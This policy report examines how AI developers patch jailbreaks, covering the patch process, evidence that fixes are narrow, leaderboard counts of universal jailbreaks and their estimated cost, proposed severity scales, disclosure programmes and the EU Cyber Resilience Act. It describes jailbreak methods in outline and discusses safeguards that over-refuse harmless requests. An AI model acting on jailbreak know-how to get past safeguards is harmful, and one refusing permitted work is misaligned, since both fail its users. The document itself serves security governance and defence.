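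In the March-to-July example, the later jailbreak was a surprise. But when GPT-5.6 was released, AISI already expected more jailbreaks of the same kind, and OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks. A law that barred release for as long as AISI could find a universal jailbreak would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market, perhaps permanently.

### How a developer patches a hosted model

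OpenAI promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" jailbreaks reported after launch. It also says it will keep its automated search running and has a rapid response team, but it doesn't say how long any of this should take. A patch involves more steps than those three. Suppose a researcher reports a technique that gets hacking help from a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own servers.

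The developer's staff first reproduce the attack, which requires the same model and settings the researcher used. They need to run it many times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and these runs give them a success rate to compare with later. They also work out which safeguards failed, since a request the classifiers missed needs a different fix from one they flagged but a second system let through.

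Next, the staff write variants of the attack, because a classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise little more than its wording. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends turning every jailbreak that red teams discover into a reusable template, so that later tests also cover its variants.

The staff then change one or more safeguards. They can rewrite the policy that the blocking system applies, make a classifier more sensitive, retrain it on the variants, or retrain the model itself, which is usually the slowest option. One report may require several patches, because GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read the model's internal activations. These activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each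 model. The smallest model, Luna, has no such classifiers and would need a different fix.

Before releasing the patch, the developer checks how many harmless requests it blocks. This check is easy to neglect under a deadline, because the quickest way to stop an attack is to refuse everything that resembles it. OpenAI's hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company admits that this hinders harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

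OpenAI's biology tests of the models without their classifiers show the trade-off. GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals on 69.6% of harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 98.9%. On the most dangerous requests, the share of safe answers fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Outsiders can now check both sides to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under common jailbreak techniques.

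The developer can deploy the patch to all users at once, without anyone installing anything, because every request passes through its servers. But the same model may be available through a chat website, a coding tool and a programming interface, and OpenAI gives vetted security professionals looser settings than everyone else. The developer has to make sure the patch is active everywhere it should be.

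The last step is to retest the patched model. Replaying the original prompts shows whether the patch blocks the attack as reported. Testing new variants that staff kept out of the training data shows whether it also blocks similar attacks. The most informative retest is to let the people who found the jailbreak try again from scratch. If they needed six hours before the patch and 40 hours after it, the patch has added 34 hours of expert work for the next attacker. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for either release.

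Scoring the retest is also difficult. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. At these error rates, automated grading alone could not confirm that a model was within a limit of 0.1%, so people would have to read many of the answers.

These releases give only limited evidence of how long a patch takes. The private teams began work 36 days before GPT-5.6's general release, and OpenAI reports fixing everything they found by then, so no fix took longer than 36 days. Fixes for problems found near the end must have been much faster. The one-month deadline that Clymer and colleagues assumed therefore looks achievable for a developer with OpenAI's resources. However, a developer patching a model after release no longer has the option of delaying the launch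 if a fix runs late.

### Blocking one technique or the whole class

OpenAI blocked one technique when it reduced the success rate of its best automated attack to 0%. To block the whole class of attacks that exploit the same weakness, it would have to stop all of them, including those nobody has written yet. OpenAI has published no success rate for variants of that attack, so outsiders can't tell how much of the class it blocked.

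Other evidence from 2026 suggests that fixes are often narrow. Timm and colleagues collected jailbreak methods from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these methods instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The underlying mechanism still works in a newly written attack. GPT-5.6 fits this pattern, since AISI found new universal jailbreaks in round after round while OpenAI was fixing the earlier ones.

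A fix can also stop many jailbreaks in one subject without reducing them in others. FAR.AI's team ran the same pool of attacks on two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects tested, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its biology safeguards specifically, or the improvement may have been a side effect of other changes. Either way, a regulator who retested only biology would have concluded that the fix had worked completely.

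Sometimes the developer doesn't block even the exact technique. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unmodified. The attack was already known when the new model came out, so the developer can't blame the difficulty of predicting new attacks.

OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 cards give the share of risky hacking conversations that its monitoring system catches in a difficult test set. The share was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July, although OpenAI had been fixing jailbreaks in between. The lack of improvement is a further hint that these fixes did not make the system much better at recognising dangerous hacking requests in general. The evidence is weak because the test set was not designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI may have changed it between the two dates.

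Developers have had more success over longer periods. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences, and found them much more robust than their predecessors. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies reports that leading models had become much harder to jailbreak. It seems that a single patch mostly delays people who rely on one technique, while rebuilding the safeguards over several releases makes attacks harder in general.

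How long a patch lasts affects how much a shorter deadline helps. Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak when the developer blocks the last one, and each patch takes the full time allowed. If attackers need two days to find the next jailbreak, a 14-day deadline leaves the model exposed for 14 days out of every 16, or 88% of the time. Halving the deadline to seven days reduces this only to 78%. If attackers need 90 days, the same change cuts exposure from 13% to 7%. When patches are very narrow, the developer would do better to make the next jailbreak harder to find than to patch faster.

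This calculation assumes the model is either exposed or safe, which is too pessimistic about imperfect patches. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so the work grows rapidly for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. If a patch lets 95% of steps through and a single block ends the attempt, a 100-step attack succeeds only 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). Attackers can retry after a block, so the real figure would be higher, but repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice and ban the account. The same patch would rarely stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer. A legal test of whether a patch worked should therefore measure attackers' success on whole tasks as well as on single questions.

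### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of four leading developers. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried all 1,500 with harmful requests on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking.

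Each attack had to pass three rounds, separately for each model and subject. To pass the first two, it had to succeed on at least half of a small sample of requests. The last round used 72 requests, and the team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find one such jailbreak by random search.

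| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject. For hacking alone, the cost of finding one fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The $14,000 for the two strongest models, which many criminal groups could afford, is a lower bound calculated from a search that found no universal jailbreak, so the true cost could be far higher.

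The zeros need careful interpretation because FAR.AI's tests were very different from AISI's. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round before its release on 9 July, while FAR.AI found none in the week of 13 July. OpenAI's last fixes may explain some of the difference. But FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance, and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale. AISI's experts could adjust their attacks as they went, and could see inside the safeguards. FAR.AI also tested only written answers, not agentic tasks, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

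The leaderboard is therefore best at identifying weak safeguards, which is also the purpose of FAR.AI's accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces dangerous help. FAR.AI regards a failure as proof that the safeguards fall short of the state of the art, because other developers already use defences that would have stopped these attacks, but it does not regard a pass as proof of security.

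A law could use this approach to separate two kinds of later failure. If an old, public technique breaks a model after competitors have protected their own models against it, better engineering would have prevented the failure. That would be much harder to argue if the method were new and had taken AISI's experts hours to invent with inside access. FAR.AI also plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop, so a model that meets Version 1.0 could fail a later version even if the model hasn't changed. Lawmakers who adopted the standard would have to specify which version applies to models already on the market.

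The differences between developers also limit what one company's patch can achieve. If GPT-5.6 refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try Grok, as Timm and colleagues point out. If Grok is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, a faster patch from OpenAI prevents little harm. A patching deadline for every developer of similarly capable models would help more than a stricter deadline for the company that already has the best safeguards.

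FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but the July edition does not cover models from late 2026. A more recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, covers the misuse safeguards of 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt breaks them. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 attempts on the first model and about 49 on the second. These numbers can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, but they suggest that developers still differ considerably.

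### Models that users can download

Patching does not work for open-weight models, because users download the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and run their own copies. The developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring don't come with the weights, so a copy has similar safeguards only if the user sets them up. The model's refusal training does come with the weights, but a user who controls the computer can interfere with how the model produces its answers or retrain it to stop refusing.

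The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people most likely to misuse the model have the best reason to keep the old one. A recall would fail for the same reason. The developer can delete the file from its website, but it often doesn't know who has copies, and those people can share them.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a model of this kind. In FAR.AI's stress test, low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken version of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard. They used other open-weight models to rate those requests, because proprietary models often refused.

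DeepSeek also offers the model through its own servers, where it could add and patch classifiers like any other developer. A patch deadline could sensibly apply to that service, to other companies that host the model, and to the version that new users download. But even if DeepSeek met every deadline, an attacker with a copy downloaded before the patch could keep using the same jailbreak for years.

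A law that relies on patching would therefore have to treat downloadable models differently. One option is to assess, before release, how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. Jailbreaks discovered later would not undermine this assessment, since a jailbreak cannot give an attacker more than the unprotected model could. The test would be far stricter than the one hosted models face, and it would stop developers from publishing the weights of any model whose unprotected abilities were too dangerous. The assessment could still go out of date if people found ways to make the model more capable after release, when the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

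## Grading a new jailbreak: which ones should start a deadline

People find jailbreaks too often for a law to require a recall every time. AISI found new ones in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke two of four leading models for under $300 each. Many jailbreaks also do little harm, and some only get a model to answer an innocent question that its classifiers block as a precaution. A law that sets a patch deadline therefore has to specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the deadline applies.

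When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it and Anthropic had no agreed way to discuss how serious the reported jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so jailbreaks that help with biological weapons would need a different scale.

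### Four scores and five levels

The grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. It scores 4, the maximum, if the output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
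- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential scores 0.

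The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding scores on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, which makes sense here because a jailbreak that is twice as useful and reaches twice as many attackers could do roughly four times the damage. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Without this rule, a public, easy and broad jailbreak would get a fairly high level even if it added nothing to what attackers can already do.

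Graders may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; it can't be fixed soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that are still open.

This rule restrains a developer less than it seems to. A developer that wants a low level can give a low score for capability gain, which depends on judgement, instead of lowering the total afterwards. If it scores capability gain as zero, the grading ends there.

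Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures once it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity, but only for the worst class of jailbreak. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Few jailbreaks would fit that description, and most of the deadlines a lawmaker might want would concern less severe levels.

### What happens if a deadline depends on the total

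As a hypothetical example, a regulator could copy this design, score each axis from 0 to 4, and require a patch within 14 days for any jailbreak with a total of 12 or more.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-level hacking help, known only to a trusted tester | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The same jailbreak after someone publishes it | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
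| Slight help for beginners, already public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The developer would have 14 days to fix the third jailbreak but no deadline for fixing the first, even though a malicious user could do far more harm with the first. The first resembles the universal jailbreaks that AISI's testers found in GPT-5.6.

A confidential jailbreak leaves the developer more time, which is a reason to score it lower, but that time runs out once someone else finds the technique. The lower score also encourages researchers to publish jailbreaks, because posting one online gets it patched within two weeks, while keeping it confidential starts no deadline. A regulator could avoid both problems by starting the deadline whenever capability gain and breadth are high, and using discoverability only to shorten it.

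### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. It became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity rating, according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025).

In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. If this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw, the jailbreak is severe. If the same jailbreak happens today, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

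The flaw can still be dangerous when the level is zero. *Unraveling Log4Shell* describes it as a continuing threat wherever people have not secured the affected software. An attacker could use a jailbroken model to break into such a system, but could do the same with an ordinary scanner. The scale measures how much danger the jailbreak adds, which is what matters when deciding whether patching the model would help.

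Capability gain is an awkward measure for deciding whether a developer is complying with the law, because it depends on what other models offer. Under a rule that no model may stay on sale with an unpatched jailbreak of level 3 or above, a developer who learns of a level 3 jailbreak on Monday has to act. If a competitor releases a model on Thursday that gives everyone the same hacking help without a jailbreak, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, and the first developer complies again without having fixed anything.

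A jailbreak's level can also rise while the model stays the same. Publication raises its discoverability score. A competitor could also withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards, making help that was widely available hard to get. This second change is probably less common, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Over time, then, the comparison with help available elsewhere will mostly reduce the capability gain of old jailbreaks, which gives a developer with a slow patch a reason to wait for its competitors to catch up.

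The rule would also have to specify whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $58. If the comparison includes the help a jailbroken Grok gives, one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. That describes the risk fairly, since an attacker can use Grok instead, but it would be a perverse legal standard because each developer's duty to fix its safeguards would shrink as others neglected theirs.

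The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of security teams. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* has one group of measures for qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time, a second for those that change, and a third for the particular user's situation. A jailbreak law could borrow this separation by fixing the comparison on the day the developer receives the report. A competitor's release on Thursday would then not cancel a deadline that began on Monday, but it would lower the score of a jailbreak reported on Friday.

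### CNAS's four axes

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but divide the problem differently.

| What the grader asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one subject or across several |
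| Does it work for single answers, conversations or long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful addition. AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single questions but only partly on longer tasks. A grader who rated depth could describe it as fairly universal but not very deep, and both sides could agree on that.

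CNAS does not add its axes into a single number. This avoids odd results like those in the hypothetical table, but makes the axes harder to tie to a deadline. Its unlocks axis places "already-available capabilities" at the low end, so it also has the Log4Shell problem.

CNAS and Anthropic differ most on who does the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other developers' models and judge the severity. The government would then choose a response to match, ranging from patching the one jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more broadly or checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. Officials could also help protect the likely targets, for example by securing computer systems that a jailbroken model might attack. Of these responses, only protecting the targets would still work for a downloaded model.

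### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These three criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of the July draft.

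The Forum gives the idea broader backing among developers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named OpenAI or Meta among its partners on the July draft. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, was not on Meserole's list. The developers whose jailbreaks most need grading are likely to be the last to adopt a voluntary scale, which is a reason for a law to name a scale instead of leaving the choice to each company.

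### Severity is a poor guide to urgency

Experience in software security is a reason for caution about tying deadlines to a severity score. For years, US federal agencies set their patch deadlines largely by CVSS scores. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that CISA has replaced that approach with a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The problem was that a CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. A different score, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

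Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scales to have the same weakness, because a technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's ease and discoverability axes help predict whether attackers will use a jailbreak, but neither measures whether they are using it now.

Developers of hosted models can find out whether attackers are using a jailbreak more easily than most software makers could. A company that sells a program usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines, whereas every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. Once the developer knows a technique, it can search its records for earlier uses. A law could therefore set a moderate deadline based on severity, and a much shorter one if the search finds real attackers. The law would have to require the search, because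 finding attackers would shorten the developer's own deadline.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Someone also has to tell the developer about the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to do so. Both have experience of trying to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, has reported them himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They would benefit from the changes they propose, but much of their argument is based on the published terms of the developers' programmes.

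According to one survey, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bug bounties that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted into the program, sign a secrecy agreement and submit the jailbreak to graders who use an unpublished rubric. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher bound by one of these agreements may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

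Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy, since attackers could use a jailbreak published before it is patched. But this reason mostly no longer applies once the patch works. Software researchers traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months and then published, which protected users during the repair and pressured the company to finish it. An agreement to stay silent with no end date removes that pressure.

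Anthropic's newer channel, which accepts only jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much closer to the older custom. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic opened the channel because of the government's pressure in June, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons.

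Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have programmes for reporting security flaws, they exclude jailbreaks. Google says fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Neither option has a place to explain the technique or guarantees a reply.

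Google is partly right about the fixes. Quick patches often block little more than the reported technique, and rebuilding safeguards takes many months. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and OpenAI did patch what its private testers found before GPT-5.6's general release. Google's point about fixes is also not an argument against receiving the reports. Even a developer that needs a year to strengthen its safeguards could use a detailed description of how people get past them, and could meanwhile watch for accounts that use the technique.

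Developers exchange some of this information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* adds that they have shared whole collections of jailbreaks. This could help a fix at one company reach the others, but outside researchers can't use the arrangement to submit reports, and regulators can't use it to see how long a fix took.

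### Who should do the grading

At present the developer usually grades the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies have a reason to understate what a researcher has found, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, finds that these developers dispute its severity judgements, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee to act on a finding. If a legal deadline depended on the grade, the developer would have another reason to keep it low.

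The two authors want developers to publish their rubrics now and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count the case in public statistics. In the longer run they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period of secrecy for the repair. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how long each model took to fix. (This is separate from the clearinghouse in the June executive order, which deals with flaws in ordinary software.)

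The precedent is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's existing process. Developers can still ignore the reports.

A clearinghouse would be more independent than the developers and perhaps more trusted than the government, whose motives in the Fable 5 dispute were in question. But it couldn't make anyone fix anything unless a law gave its grades some effect. Under CNAS's plan, the grading would fall to government agencies, which can have legal powers but may also have quarrels with the company they are grading. The two could be combined, with the clearinghouse assigning the grade and a regulator enforcing the deadline.

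Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Resilient Cyber warns that a severity scale owned by the companies it applies to will have trouble gaining trust. It would prefer that the scale belong to an established industry group such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws.

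### When a developer "knows" about a jailbreak

A patch deadline normally runs from the day the developer learns of the flaw. Without a proper reporting channel, nobody can reliably say which day that was. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company had his email on its servers but could argue that no employee knew about it.

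The choice of starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose a report arrives on 1 March, and staff read it, reproduce the jailbreak and confirm its severity on 25 March. With a 14-day limit, the patch is due on 15 March if the period runs from arrival, and on 8 April if it runs from confirmation. Anthropic's promise for the worst jailbreaks runs from confirmation, so the company largely controls the starting date. Under such a rule, a developer that never reads its reports would never start the deadline, and fear of liability may give it a reason to leave them unread.

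But starting a deadline whenever a report arrives would create deadlines for worthless reports. Anthropic's private bug bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions without a single jailbreak, and this rule would have started a deadline for each one. A law could instead require each developer to run a public reporting channel that issues dated receipts, and give the developer a few days to check each report. The patch deadline would begin when the developer confirms the report or the time for checking runs out, whichever comes first. A developer could stop the countdown on a worthless report by rejecting it with reasons, and the researcher could challenge the rejection before the clearinghouse.

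Secrecy agreements would undermine even this arrangement if they stopped researchers from telling the regulator. The researcher is often the only outsider who knows when the developer received the report, and may have promised not to tell anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an exception that lets researchers notify government bodies. Without one, a deadline that starts when the developer learns of a jailbreak can hardly be enforced, because the regulator would have to rely on the developer for the start date.

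## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: deadlines for reporting and fixing flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers flaws that people discover after a product goes on sale. It deals with software and connected devices in general, from baby monitors to operating systems, rather than with jailbreaks. Manufacturers must report some flaws within 24 hours and keep fixing flaws for years after the sale.

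The Act entered into force in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including the duty to fix flaws, apply from 11 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will enforce them.

### Duties on the day of sale and duties afterwards

The Act allows a product onto the market only if the product has the security properties listed in Part I of Annex I and its manufacturer has the flaw-handling processes listed in Part II.

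Part I requires a level of security appropriate to the risks. It also contains more specific requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows they are relevant. For instance, the product must have secure default settings, be able to receive security updates, and come "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

A flaw is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that is not an official position, gives the example of a smartphone whose password check can be skipped only by someone who has the phone in hand and tampers with it using a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that this flaw is not exploitable.

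The word "known" ties the requirement to a date. In another example from the FAQ, someone discovers a flaw in a laptop that is already in a shop. The manufacturer has not broken Part I, because the requirement applies when it places the laptop on the market, and it did that before the flaw was discovered. But it may have to provide an update as soon as a customer switches the laptop on, because Part II applies by then.

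Under a law with this structure, the developer's compliance in the March-to-July example would depend on what it did about the jailbreak from July onwards. The jailbreak would not be treated as proof that the developer broke the rules in March.

Part II applies throughout the support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. During this period the manufacturer must fix flaws, keep testing the product, publish information about fixed flaws, and provide an address for reporting new ones. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the guidance tells manufacturers to review regularly whether newly discovered threats require changes to their tests. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not keep testing its model only against the attacks known when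 the model was approved. The law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding but that regulators are likely to follow it.

### Reports have fixed deadlines

Article 14 sets deadlines for reporting an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that attackers are already using. Suppose a manufacturer becomes aware of such attacks at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026.

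| Report | Deadline | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday 6 October, 9 a.m. |
| Notification with general details of the flaw, the attack and any countermeasures | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 8 October, 9 a.m. |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other countermeasure is available | 3 November, if the fix is ready on 20 October |

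The manufacturer sends these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

The 14 days start only when a fix or other countermeasure is available, so they do not limit how long the repair can take. If the fix were not ready until 20 January, the final report would be due on 3 February. If the manufacturer never produced a fix or any other countermeasure, the final report would never be due, although the national team can ask for interim reports.

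Most flaws never trigger these deadlines. The Act exempts flaws found through good-faith testing, and the European Commission's FAQ applies this exemption even to unpatched flaws. If an ethical hacker reports such a flaw through a bug bounty and there is no evidence that attackers have used it, the manufacturer may report it to the authorities but does not have to. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said in a September webinar that even a published exploit does not count as active exploitation if nobody has observed an attack.

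The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware, which raises the same problem as a developer leaving its jailbreak reports unread. SCHUTZWERK explains that under the July guidance, a manufacturer has to assess a suspicious signal without delay. It becomes aware once this initial assessment shows with reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its product. A worthless report therefore doesn't start the deadlines, and a manufacturer can't gain time by postponing the assessment.

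A manufacturer can still avoid becoming aware of attacks by not looking for them. The European Commission's FAQ lists several ways it might learn of them, including customer complaints, security firms' reports and its own monitoring, but adds that the reporting rules do not require it to monitor any of these sources. The Act does require a contact point that people can reach by means other than automated tools. Such a contact point would have helped Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply when he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak.

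Unlike the rest of the Act, the reporting duty applies to products that manufacturers sold before the Act took effect. It also continues after a product's support period has ended. However, Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers do not have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September 2026.

### Fixes have none

Part II requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks, but sets no deadline in days. The European Commission's FAQ gives three examples of how the risk affects what manufacturers must do.

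- A flaw in a smart home hub lets remote attackers run their own code on it and control other devices in the house. The manufacturer may have to provide a patch immediately.
- A Wi-Fi router contains a faulty piece of code that the router never runs. The manufacturer may have to document the flaw, but can wait for the next regular release to remove the code.
- An attacker could get into an office printer, but only after breaking a seal, taking the printer apart and soldering wires to its circuit board. The manufacturer may only have to document the flaw and advise its users.

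A single deadline would suit these products badly. Fourteen days, for example, would be too long for the hub and would force the router's manufacturer to rush out an update that protects nobody. Without one, though, a manufacturer can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept 20 days, and the regulator has to argue about each case afterwards.

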